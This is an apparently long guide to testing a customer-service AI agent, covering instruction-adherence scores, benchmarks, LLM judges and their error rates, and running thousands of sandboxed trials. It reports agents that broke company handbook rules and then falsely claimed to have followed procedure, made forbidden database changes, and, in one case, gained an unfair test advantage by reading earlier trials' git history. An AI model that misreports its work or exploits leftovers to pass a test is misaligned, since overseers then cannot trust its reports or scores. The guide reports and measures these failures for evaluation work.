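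The test result contains two versions of the reply. The field generatedData holds the text that the language model produced, and actualValue holds what the agent told the customer after any modifications. Suppose the model writes that it has refunded €38, and a later step shortens the message and drops the amount. The model followed its instructions, but Mara never learned how much she would get. Salesforce describes the test as an evaluation of the generated response, so the result could still be HIGH. When a reply is faulty, the problem lies in the model or its instructions if the two fields match, but may lie in the step that modified the reply if they differ.

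Suppose the shop's 1,000 trials produce 820 HIGH, 60 LOW and 120 UNCERTAIN results. Its adherence score depends on how it treats the UNCERTAIN ones.

| Treatment of the 120 UNCERTAIN results | Calculation | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as LOW | 820/1,000 | 82% |
| Count them as HIGH | 940/1,000 | 94% |
| Leave them out | 820/880 | 93.2% |

If the HIGH and LOW labels are right, the true figure lies between 82% and 94%. Leaving out the uncertain results puts the score near the top of that range because it assumes that the agent did as well in those conversations as in the rest, though they may well be harder. It also means that the score can rise when the judge becomes less decisive, even if the agent hasn't improved. If a new version of the judge changed all 60 LOW results to UNCERTAIN, the score would rise to 100% with no additional HIGH results.

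The shop can publish the range and then narrow it by reading the 120 uncertain transcripts. If a reviewer found that the agent had followed its instructions in 70 of them, adherence would be 890/1,000, or 89%. That 89% may still include conversations with mistakes, because a HIGH result doesn't necessarily mean that the agent followed every rule.

ServiceNow's *Reference for agentic evaluations* (2026) defines a similar metric, goal adherence, as whether the agent "stayed within its defined scope and instructions". Task completeness is a separate metric. Goal adherence needs no ground truth, meaning an expected answer written for each case, so it is easy to apply to thousands of transcripts, but the grader has to work out which rules applied. ServiceNow also sorts problems into six categories, including scope violation, where an agent responds to a request outside its remit. Giving Mara tax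 advice would be a scope violation. Refunds are within the agent's remit, so refunding her kettle without verifying her identity doesn't clearly fit that category or any of the other five.

Not every vendor scores adherence separately. Microsoft documents three groups of test methods for agents, based on text matching, similarity and quality. To get a high quality rating, the agent must attempt an answer, and its response must be relevant, complete and grounded in the available information. An agent could meet all four conditions without verifying anyone's identity. With any of these tools, the shop would still need its own check for that rule.

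### Word ratios and company handbooks

Published scores for instruction following range from above 80% to about 1% for the same model, depending on what the instructions ask for.

IFEval, the oldest of the tests still in common use, has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that code can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Its strict score checks each response as written. The loose score also checks versions without bold or italic markers, without the first line or without the last, and accepts the response if any version passes. This avoids failing a response just because it opens with "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass one that was over the word limit until the code removed a line. IFEval's scores remain a standard format, and *IndicIFEval* (2026) applies them to 14 Indic languages, but the original test no longer separates good models from mediocre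 ones. By July 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80%.

That figure comes from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* by Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025). They suspected that models had learned to follow IFEval's 25 types of constraint and little else, so they wrote a new test, IFBench, with 58 other constraints in 300 prompts. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the response. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench.

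Scores have risen considerably since. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. But a model can have strong general ability and still score low. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported in May that three Claude models scored only 54% to 59%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of a broad index of model capability.

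A model's IFBench rank is also a poor guide to how well it follows company rules. HANDBOOK.md puts an agent in a fictional company with files, email and chat, and gives it a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Each of the 65 tasks has its own altered version of a handbook, so that remembering another version doesn't help. Code makes 824 checks across the tasks, 592 for things the agent should have done and 232 for things it shouldn't have. On the July 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting every criterion in 36.2% of trials. Grok 4.3, which leads IFBench, did so in 0.8% of trials at its default setting and 1.9% at a higher one.

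These scores depend on more than whether the agent follows instructions. An agent in HANDBOOK.md also has to find the handbook, extract its text and make about 30 tool calls, and it can fail at any of these steps. But this is much closer to a support agent's work than the IFBench task of balancing statements and questions, so the shop shouldn't choose a model for refunds by its IFBench rank.

Long lists of rules appear to be harder to follow. In AGENTIF, success generally fell as prompts grew longer or contained more rules, and models almost never followed every rule in prompts of more than 6,000 words. Longer prompts may also describe harder jobs, so length may not be the only cause. AGENTIF tested models from 2025 or earlier, and its near-zero result is out of date. The shortest handbooks in HANDBOOK.md are about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, and the best models now complete some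 of those tasks without a mistake. Most trials still fail, which is a reason to remove rules that the agent doesn't need.

### Conditions, conflicts and ignored checks

Models have particular trouble with conditional rules, which apply only in some situations. Qi and colleagues found that these rules make up about 42.6% of the instructions in the real applications they examined. GPT-4o followed 58.0% of the plainly stated rules and 35.1% of the conditional ones.

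A model can break a conditional rule because it doesn't notice the condition or because it fails to do what the rule asks. To separate these causes, Qi and colleagues took the conditional rules that four models had broken and told the models to follow those rules unconditionally. More than 30% of the errors then disappeared, so the models had probably misjudged the condition in those cases. The shop can repeat the experiment with its six failed injury trials by telling the agent outright to pass the customer to a human. If the agent then does so, the instructions need a clearer description of what counts as an injury.

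About a quarter of AGENTIF's prompts also contain rules about other rules, such as which one takes precedence. The models generally did worst when they had to select one of several rules and ignore the rest.

Formatting rules can conflict with the task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A model can hardly obey that constraint and still write a usable recipe. When they trained a model to satisfy such constraints, its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The shop's 80-word limit could do similar harm if the agent left out the refund amount to stay within it, so the limit has the lowest priority in the shop's table.

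Panavas and colleagues read failed HANDBOOK.md trials to find out how agents break rules that they have evidently read. In the dismissal task, GPT-5.5 obeyed the vice-president in every trial they examined. In one, it searched for written authorisation from the two people entitled to give it, found none and went ahead. In a finance task, any item over $5,000 needed a manager's approval, but the approval for one $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had written the approval, mistook the analyst for the finance controller and cleared the item.

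Gemini 3.5 Flash skipped a check. A handbook required laboratory results less than six months old, and the date in the filename showed that the results were one day too old. The agent submitted the case without opening the file, then reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". Nearly every failed trial ended with a similar claim.

These are selected examples without counts, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is, but they do show what a grader has to look for. A check that only confirms that the agent called the identity tool would pass an agent that received "no match" and paid anyway, so the shop's rule requires the identity check to succeed. The agent's own account of whether it followed the rules is not evidence.

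### Adherence late in a conversation

A support agent receives its instructions at the start of a conversation but may need them twenty messages later. MultiChallenge tests this in its instruction retention category, where the user gives an instruction in the first turn and the model should still follow it in the last. The other three categories test remembering what the user said, revising a text over several rounds and staying consistent with earlier answers.

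When *MultiChallenge* first appeared, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%. Scores were low partly because Scale Labs kept only conversations that at least three of six leading models had failed. By spring 2026, Muse Spark led with 75.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro with 69.2%. Some of the apparent progress may come from changes to the test. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) explains that Scale Labs had meanwhile replaced the judge and revised 54 tasks to make them less ambiguous. It also reports that instruction retention was one of the two skills that improved most, while revising a text remained the hardest.

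Adherence still weakens as conversations go on. *SEQUOR* (2026) uses simulated users and rules taken from real conversations, and varies when the rules appear. Accuracy declined in longer conversations even when the model had only one rule to follow, and declined much more when it had to follow several rules that the user had introduced one after another. The type of rule may also matter. According to the title of *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), agents become less likely to follow prohibitions but keep following instructions to do something. If that holds for customer service, the ban on promising delivery dates would need more tests late in conversations than the rule about stating the amount.

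Panavas and colleagues also suspect that agents follow a handbook less closely after many turns and tool calls. Their evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from reading transcripts, and the failing agents could often still quote the sections they had broken.

The shop can look for the effect by recording the turn at which each rule applied and calculating adherence separately for early and late turns. A lower score in late turns wouldn't prove that length caused it, since difficult customers also have longer conversations. For a fairer test, the shop can run two versions of case 17, one where Mara asks for her refund straight away and one where she first asks harmless questions about kettles for ten turns. Her order, the policy and the criteria stay the same, so a clear difference in how often the agent verifies her identity would be due to the longer conversation.

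If the agent skips the identity check, repeating the rule in the instructions may help, but the shop could also enforce it in software outside the model, as Panavas and colleagues recommend for the most important rules. The refund tool could reject every request until an identity check has succeeded, and an ordinary software test could confirm that the block works.

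## Checking the automated judge

An ordinary software test can confirm that the refund tool rejects requests from unverified customers, but checking whether the agent follows the ban on promising delivery dates still depends on an LLM judge. Before the shop reports an adherence figure for that rule, it needs to know how often the judge is wrong and whether it more often misses violations or flags acceptable replies.

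### Setting up the judge

The judge's prompt includes the question and a rubric, which is a written definition of a promise with examples. "It will arrive on Friday" breaks the rule, and "most parcels take three to five days" doesn't. The owner of the rule has to decide whether "should be with you by Friday" counts as a promise, because otherwise the model's verdict may differ each time.

Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each criterion and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Otherwise, the judge would have to record a pass or a fail without enough evidence. As with UNCERTAIN results, a person should read the transcripts marked "Unknown", because leaving them out can inflate the score.

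Written criteria can bring an automated judge much closer to human judgment. *VitaBench* uses a judge that checks each trial against a list of small requirements, such as a restaurant within 500 metres. On one agent's trials, the judge's agreement with people had a Cohen's κ of 0.83, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Without the list, κ fell to 0.02, and the share of trials the judge passed rose from 20% to 91%.

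The judge also needs the right part of the transcript. VitaBench's conversations are long, so its judge reads them in overlapping segments and carries forward a record of the requirements the agent has met. When the judge read each transcript whole, κ dropped to 0.60. A requirement marked as met stays met, which suits a rule like "tell the customer the amount". For a prohibition, the shop would have to reverse this and count a promise in any segment as a violation.

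Cutting text to save space is riskier. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested a model that approved or rejected each database change before an agent could make it. The model received only the most recent messages, and only the first 800 characters of each. In one retail trial, the order's status was at character 950 of a tool result, so the model rejected a legitimate order change five times, repeatedly objecting that nothing confirmed the status. In another, the excerpt no longer included the identity check, so the model treated the customer as unverified. A judge that read only the end of Mara's conversation could make the same mistake.

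The shop should use a dated version of the judge's model and store its name with the prompt. If the provider retires that version, the replacement is a new grader and needs its own validation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) separately tests a judge's accuracy, its bias, whether its errors coincide with those of other judges, and whether software can read its output. Teams can easily overlook the output format, but in Im's experiment an unreadable response counted as a failed trial.

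Somebody also has to connect the judge's verdict to a decision. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. In 220 conversations, it described 114 problems with order confirmation or the cart in its notes and filed 113 of them under brand voice. All 220 conversations passed the release check, which ignored the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule in the code.

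### Labels from two people

To measure the judge's errors, the shop needs transcripts that people have judged. If the agent breaks the rule in 5% of conversations, a random sample of 100 will contain about five violations, too few to show what share of violations the judge misses. So the shop also looks for suspicious transcripts. It can search the agent's messages for weekdays, dates and words like "tomorrow", then add some transcripts that the judge flagged and a random selection of the rest. It should record how it chose each transcript, because the sample no longer reflects how common violations are.

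Two people then label every transcript independently, without seeing the judge's verdict, and settle their disagreements afterwards. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used this procedure to check a judge that looked for lies in agents' conversations. The annotators labelled 30 dialogues for developing the judge's prompt and another 30 only after the prompt was final. The second set was needed because people can adjust a rubric until it fits the examples they are using to develop it. To qualify, a judge needed a κ of at least 0.70 on both sets, and people could reject no more than 15% of the lies it reported. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 qualified. With 30 dialogues in each set, one or two labels could have changed the result.

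The people may not agree with each other either. In Im's study, two annotators gave the same answer about policy compliance in 65% of 120 trials. After they met to clarify the criterion and labelled the trials again, this rose to 74%, but κ was still only 0.31. People agree more when the criteria are clearer. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people checked chatbot responses against specific violations and agreed 88.9% of the time, with a κ of 0.76. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a κ of 0.71, which is nearly as often as they agreed with each other. If two of the shop's employees can't agree on what counts as a promise, the shop should rewrite the rubric before concluding that the judge is at fault.

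### Rare violations

Suppose version 43 of the agent follows the delivery rule in 95% of conversations. Suppose also that the judge accepts 97% of compliant conversations and catches 80% of violations. Two runs of the suite, 2,000 trials in all, would then give these invented results.

| | Judge accepts | Judge flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent complied | 1,843 | 57 | 1,900 |
| Agent promised a date | 20 | 80 | 100 |
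| Total | 1,863 | 137 | 2,000 |

The judge's verdicts give an adherence rate of 1,863/2,000, or 93.15%, which is lower than the true 95%. Only 80 of its 137 flags, about 58%, are correct. The judge misclassifies a much smaller share of compliant trials than of violations, but there are 19 times as many compliant trials, so wrong flags outnumber missed violations.

The judge agrees with people on 1,923 of the 2,000 trials, or 96.15%. That sounds excellent until one considers a judge that accepts everything, which would agree 95% of the time and catch nothing. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

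κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side accepts and flags. For this judge, pₑ is 0.95 × 0.9315 + 0.05 × 0.0685, or about 0.888, which gives a κ of 0.66, compared with 0 for the judge that accepts everything.

But κ also depends on how common violations are. If half the trials in the labelled sample were violations, the same judge would have a κ of 0.77 and only 4% of its flags would be wrong. On that sample it would easily meet the two requirements for the lie detector above, yet 42% of its flags in the shop's suite would be wrong. The shop should therefore also report the share of compliant trials the judge accepts and the share of violations it catches, since neither depends on how common violations are.

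Raw agreement overstates judges' quality in published research too. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges on MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbot replies. Raw agreement with people exceeded κ by 34 to 41 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a κ of 0.51. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people considered a tie, which probably explains part of the gap.

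Small errors matter when a decision depends on a threshold. ServiceNow's *Agentic evaluation run results* recommends "Proceed with confidence" if an agent completes at least 90% of its tasks and "Deploy with caution" just below that. It gives these default thresholds without error rates for the judge that produces the score. With the shop's judge, an agent that really succeeded 90% of the time would score 89.3% and be rated "Deploy with caution".

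### Correcting the reported rate

If the shop knows both of the judge's error rates, it can correct the adherence figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

corrected adherence = (r + c − 1) / (a + c − 1)

where r is the adherence that the judge reports, a is the share of compliant trials it accepts, and c is the share of violations it catches. For version 43, this recovers the true figure:

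(0.9315 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.7315 / 0.77 = 0.95

The shop has only estimates of a and c. If it estimated a at 0.95 instead of 0.97, the corrected figure would be 97.5%, and at 0.99 it would be 92.6%. An error in c changes the figure less because violations are rare. Estimating c at 0.70 instead of 0.80 would give 94.3%.

The correction becomes unstable when a + c is close to 1, meaning the judge accepts good and bad trials at almost the same rate. If a were 0.90 and c were 0.20, the denominator would be 0.1, and any error in r would grow tenfold. The formula also fails when a judge flags nothing. In one batch of 100 conversations with the coffee brand's agent, the release check reported no failures, while reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With r equal to 1, the formula gives a pass rate of 100% or more, so it can't reveal any of those defects.

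The labelled sample can contain a larger share of violations than the suite, as Lee and colleagues show, because a and c are rates within each group. But the shop has to adjust its estimates if it chose transcripts by the judge's verdict. Suppose its staff label all 137 flagged trials and 200 of the 1,863 accepted ones, and find two missed promises among the 200. Without an adjustment, the judge appears to have caught 80 of 82 violations, or 98%. But each accepted transcript in the sample represents about nine in the suite, so the two misses represent about 19. The judge therefore caught about 80 of 99, or 81%. The search for dates and weekdays is still worth doing because this estimate of misses rests on only two transcripts.

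A few hundred labels don't make the corrected figure of 95% very precise. Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that 200 labels, even with the best split between violations and compliant trials, would leave it uncertain by about 3.6 percentage points either way. The correction added only 1.85 points. If the shop's staff ignored the judge and read 200 random transcripts, the uncertainty would be about 3.0 points. Both calculations assume that the trials are independent. The judge is still useful for finding violations, but the shop might get a better single estimate of adherence without it.

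Reusing the labels for later versions would save labeling work, but it can cause a false alarm. Suppose version 44 also complies 95% of the time, but it says more about shipping, and the judge accepts only 94% of its compliant conversations. The judge's pass rate is then 90.3%. Correcting this with version 43's error rates gives 91.3%, so compliance appears to have fallen by almost four points when it hasn't changed.

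Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such an error in real data. In a comparison of two models on biology questions, a correction that used the same judge error rates for both confidently ranked the worse model higher. The shop should label a sample from each version, at least until it has evidence that the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Judges on agent transcripts

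Im's study, the most direct test of judges on customer-service agents, covers 2,160 trials of τ²-bench's airline and retail cases. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the transcript and tool calls without the policy or the expected answer, then passed or failed the whole trial. It agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 trials that the benchmark failed.

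Because benchmarks also contain mistakes, Im and a colleague labelled whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 trials, without seeing any automatic verdicts. The benchmark matched their labels in an estimated 82% of trials and the judge in 58%. In 11 trials, the agent changed the database when it should not have, for example by cancelling a booking that the policy protected. The table shows how judges did with full transcripts.

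| Judge | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct trials failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

Adding the policy hardly affected the two weaker models. It made the strongest one so strict that it caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed most of the correct trials. A short program that checked whether the database had changed only when the case called for it also caught all 11, but failed only two correct trials. The program requires someone to record the expected answer for each case, as the shop already does, and it can't detect a refund of the wrong amount.

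On policy compliance, neither the judge nor any of Im's other automatic methods beat answering "compliant" every time, which would have been right in about 69% of trials. The two people also had trouble agreeing on this question. Im asked the judges for one verdict on the whole trial, not a separate answer for each rule. The results are therefore strong evidence against asking a judge whether a conversation went well, but they don't show how well a judge would answer one narrow question about delivery dates.

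*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) suggests that automated judges are better at narrow questions. Three people labelled each of 200 instances of coding agents' behaviour. The judges agreed well with these labels on limited checks, such as whether the agent had exhausted its resources, but struggled with instruction following, which required tracking everything the agent did through a long log.

### Repeated verdicts and bias

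Im's main judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, so asking it again would have corrected very little. Other judges are less steady. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had judges compare pairs of responses, and found that it took an average of 11 judgments for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50. The shop can check how steady its own judge is by having it grade the labelled transcripts three times. A majority vote reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes consistently.

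Norman and colleagues found that two of their judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly consistent but strongly biased. Qwen preferred the reply in one position about 69% of the time, even though it saw every pair in both orders. This bias doesn't affect the shop when the judge reads one transcript at a time. If the shop asks the judge which of two versions served Mara better, it should run the comparison in both orders. Preference for longer replies was negligible in all 21 judges.

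A judge that does well on one kind of task may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers. A public ranking therefore can't replace checking the judge against the shop's own labelled transcripts.

Judges may also favour output from their own model. Im cites earlier research on this bias but doesn't measure it. VitaBench used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge because that model wasn't among the agents it tested, though two newer Claude models were. If the shop is comparing agents built on different models, it should check whether its judge misses more violations by the agent from its own model family.

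### Several judges

A majority vote among several judges can reduce errors, but it helps less when the judges get the same items wrong, as language models often do. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. They judged how pairs of short texts related, for instance whether one followed from the other, and 100 people had labelled each item. Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

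effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is about 2.2. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items in the first dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In the other two datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed on an item in the first dataset, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

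*SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling product data for online shops, reports a better result for panels. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Without human labels, a team also can't know which judge is best, so a panel may be the safer choice.

The two studies also differ on whether using judges from different companies helps. In SynthAVE, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Neither study used agent transcripts, but Im's table gives some indication of how much judges' errors might overlap on them. Without the policy, GPT-4.1-mini passed ten of the 11 forbidden changes and GPT-4.1 passed nine, so both must have passed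 at least eight of the same changes.

Disagreement between judges is still a good way to choose transcripts for a person to read. In Kohli's first dataset, the majority was right on 91% of the items when the judges were unanimous, but on only 63% when at least one disagreed. The shop could run two judges from different families and have someone read the transcripts they disagree on, along with a sample of the rest. It could also use code to search for weekdays and dates. This would flag many harmless messages, but it would find "by Friday" even when both judges missed it.

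## Running thousands of trials

Before it releases version 43, the shop wants 25 trials of each of its 200 cases instead of the usual five. That makes 5,000 conversations, too many for anyone to watch. The harness has to run them unattended, and the shop has to decide in advance what should happen when something breaks.

### From submission to report

When somebody submits a test job, the harness first records the version of everything that could affect the result: the agent's instructions and tools, the models and prompts behind the agent, simulator and judge, and the test cases. Nobody should change any of these until the job ends. If a colleague corrected the refund policy two hours in, the early and late trials would test different agents, and their average result wouldn't be a valid measure of either one.

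The harness in NVIDIA's *Evaluation CLI*, which tests voice agents on simulated calls, saves the settings of every run. When somebody resumes an interrupted run, the harness compares the new settings, including the judge's model and pass threshold, with the saved ones, but it only gives a warning if they differ. Salesforce's *Considerations for the Testing API* warns that results may change because the company keeps improving its testing service, which testers can't control.

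Next, the harness puts the 5,000 trials in a queue in random order. If it ran them case by case, a ten-minute outage at the model provider could ruin every trial of Mara's case and leave most other cases untouched. Worker programs take trials from the queue. For each one, a worker creates a clean environment, runs the conversation, saves the transcript and final database, and deletes the environment.

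Grading can wait until the conversations are over. Inspect, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can save conversations without scores and grade them later, or regrade them after the rubric changes (UK AISI, *Scoring Workflow*). *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) regraded stored results from several benchmarks and found that changing only the scoring rule moved scores by up to 20.9 percentage points.

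Finally, the harness averages the trials within each case, averages the cases, and reports how many trials it couldn't grade.

### How long 5,000 conversations take

If a trial takes three minutes, running 5,000 trials one at a time takes 250 hours. Running them 50 at a time takes five hours. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) cut their evaluation time from weeks to hours by spreading the evaluations over hundreds of virtual machines.

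Adding machines speeds up testing only until it reaches the model provider's rate limit, which caps the number of requests per minute. UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* names these limits as the main constraint, rather than the tester's own computers or network. If the shop's agent calls its model ten times per three-minute trial, fifty parallel trials make about 167 calls a minute. If the provider allows only 100, the shop can finish at most ten trials a minute, and the job takes 500 minutes, or 8 hours and 20 minutes. Thirty parallel trials would be enough to reach that speed, and starting more would only make them wait.

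Inspect automatically opens more connections while the provider can handle them, up to a default maximum of 100 per model, and reduces the number when requests hit the rate limit. LivePerson's *Scale AI agents for high availability and load*, a guide from a customer-messaging company, suggests starting with 10 to 15 simultaneous conversations and watching for rate-limit errors. It also warns that testing an agent already in production adds to the load from real customers.

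### Ten thousand cases once or a thousand cases ten times

Testing services also set limits, and Salesforce describes its limits differently in two places. Its customer training page lists a maximum of 10 test jobs at once in a 10-hour time frame, with up to 1,000 cases each. Its developer documentation lists the same case limit and a maximum of 10 runs in progress at any time, but no 10-hour window. If the window applies, a customer can run up to 10,000 tests in 10 hours. Otherwise, a new job can start whenever an old one finishes.

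A customer could use those 10,000 tests to run 10,000 different cases once or 1,000 cases ten times. Running more cases covers more situations and usually makes the average more precise, while repeating cases shows which ones the agent handles unreliably. The shop mostly has to repeat cases, because it has only 200 and would need months to write thousands more with defensible answers.

How many trials the shop puts in each job matters more. If each job lists the 200 cases once, 25 trials take 25 jobs, and under the stricter reading the last five jobs can't start until 20 hours after the first. If the service accepts duplicate rows, the shop can list every case five times in each job and needs only five jobs.

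Ada, another company that sells support agents, limits its testing tool, *Simulations*, to 3,000 simulations a day and 1,000 stored test cases. The shop's 5,000 trials would take two days there, and running 10,000 different cases would require a higher limit.

### What the job costs

The cost of a trial is the sum, over all calls by the agent, simulator and judge, of

input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

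The agent usually receives most of the input tokens because the harness resends the instructions and the whole conversation at every call. Suppose the instructions and tool descriptions take up 5,000 tokens and each call adds 500 to the conversation. Ten calls then use 50,000 tokens for the instructions and tool descriptions and 500 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 22,500 for the conversation.

The table uses the sample prices in UK AISI's *Setting Limits*: $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. The token counts are invented.

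| Part | Model | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 | 72,500 | 2,000 | $0.165 |
| Simulator | GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 12,000 | 300 | $0.001 |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 18,000 | 900 | $0.045 |
| Total | | 19 | 102,500 | 3,200 | $0.211 |

At that rate, 5,000 trials cost about $1,060. Caching can lower the bill, because providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. In the same price list, storing text with Sonnet 5.5 costs $2.50 per million tokens, and reusing it costs $0.10. If every call reuses the text from the one before, the agent's cost per trial falls from 16.5 cents to 5 cents, slightly more than the judge's, and the whole job costs about $480.

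Prices vary so much between models that a cost estimate for one is of little use for another. On Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard, which doesn't count savings from caching, one pass through the 50 cases with a 2025 model cost between $0.31 and $180.49. The most expensive run, with Claude Opus 4.1, scored 54%, while o4-mini scored 56% for $11.36.

A small pilot gives the shop real token counts. LivePerson recommends three to five conversations before a full run, which is enough to find a wrong setting. For a cost estimate, 50 randomly chosen trials would be better, since a few very long conversations can account for much of the bill. Limits on turns, tokens or dollars per trial also cap the cost if an agent gets stuck in a loop overnight.

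### A sandbox for every trial

The test agent can issue refunds, so it has to work in a sandbox, a copy of the shop's systems that is cut off from real customers and payments. Testing software doesn't always provide one. In Ada's software, API tools, which let the agent call other systems, are live by default and send real requests during a simulation. If the shop's refund tool were live and Mara were a real customer, 25 successful trials of her case could pay her €950. A tester can instead have the simulation generate the tool's responses from a written description of the records, which is safe but leaves no real refunds table to check.

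Each trial needs its own sandbox, because changes left by one trial can affect the next. They can lower the score, for example when the agent finds that an earlier trial has already refunded Mara's kettle, but they can also raise it. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a record of changes to files, from earlier trials. A support agent could get similar help from a note on Mara's account that reads "identity verified, €38 refunded for order 5517".

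Trials that share resources may not fail independently. If ten trials run on one machine and it runs out of memory, all ten may fail, and those failures provide much less evidence about the agent than ten independent failures would.

The safest solution is to give each trial its own copy of the database and delete it afterwards. If copying takes too long, the shop can create 25 copies of Mara's account and order, so that no two trials use the same records. The harness can also compare the starting records with the test case before every trial and block the trial if they differ.

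### How much the machines affect the score

Even in clean environments, the hardware can change the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting shut down a task's environment as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and the most generous had no limit.

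Under the strictest resource limit, 5.8% of trials ended in an infrastructure error. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. With no limit, the error rate fell to 0.5% and the success rate rose by almost four more percentage points, as agents could use methods that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest one.

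Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software. It ran 227 problems ten times each, and a fivefold increase in memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups match.

These experiments used coding agents, which install software and run large programs. A refund agent mostly sends text and looks up records, so the shop has little reason to expect a six-point gain from a bigger server.

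Time limits may matter more. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of the failed trials on the repaired Terminal-Bench had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with one harness than with another, and most of that gap disappeared when the agents had up to 32 times as long. Support conversations are shorter, but they also depend on how quickly the provider responds. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, though it hasn't measured the effect.

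To compare versions 42 and 43, the shop should run both on the same evening and mix their trials in one queue, so that a slow hour at the provider affects both about equally. This costs twice as much as running only version 43 and reusing last month's result for version 42, but that older result is a weaker comparison because the provider, the testing service or the machines may have changed since.

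### Failed, timed out or invalid

When a trial ends without a refund for Mara, the harness has to record why. The shop uses four statuses.

| Status | Meaning | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Every grader accepted the trial | The agent verifies Mara and refunds €38 | Counts as a pass |
| Failed | The agent had a fair chance and a grader rejected the trial | The agent pays without an identity check | Counts as a failure |
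| Timed out | The agent used up its turns or working time | The agent keeps asking for the same postcode | Counts as a failure, with its own total |
| Invalid | Something outside the agent prevented a fair trial | The test database didn't load | Has no result, so the shop reruns it |

If trials can't be marked invalid, a technical fault can look like misconduct. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models ran companies in a simulated supply chain. When a call to a model failed, the software recorded an order of zero and a rule violation. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and eight of GPT-6 Luna's. Luna had hit a limit of 20 requests a minute, and its failures stopped once the software stayed within the limit.

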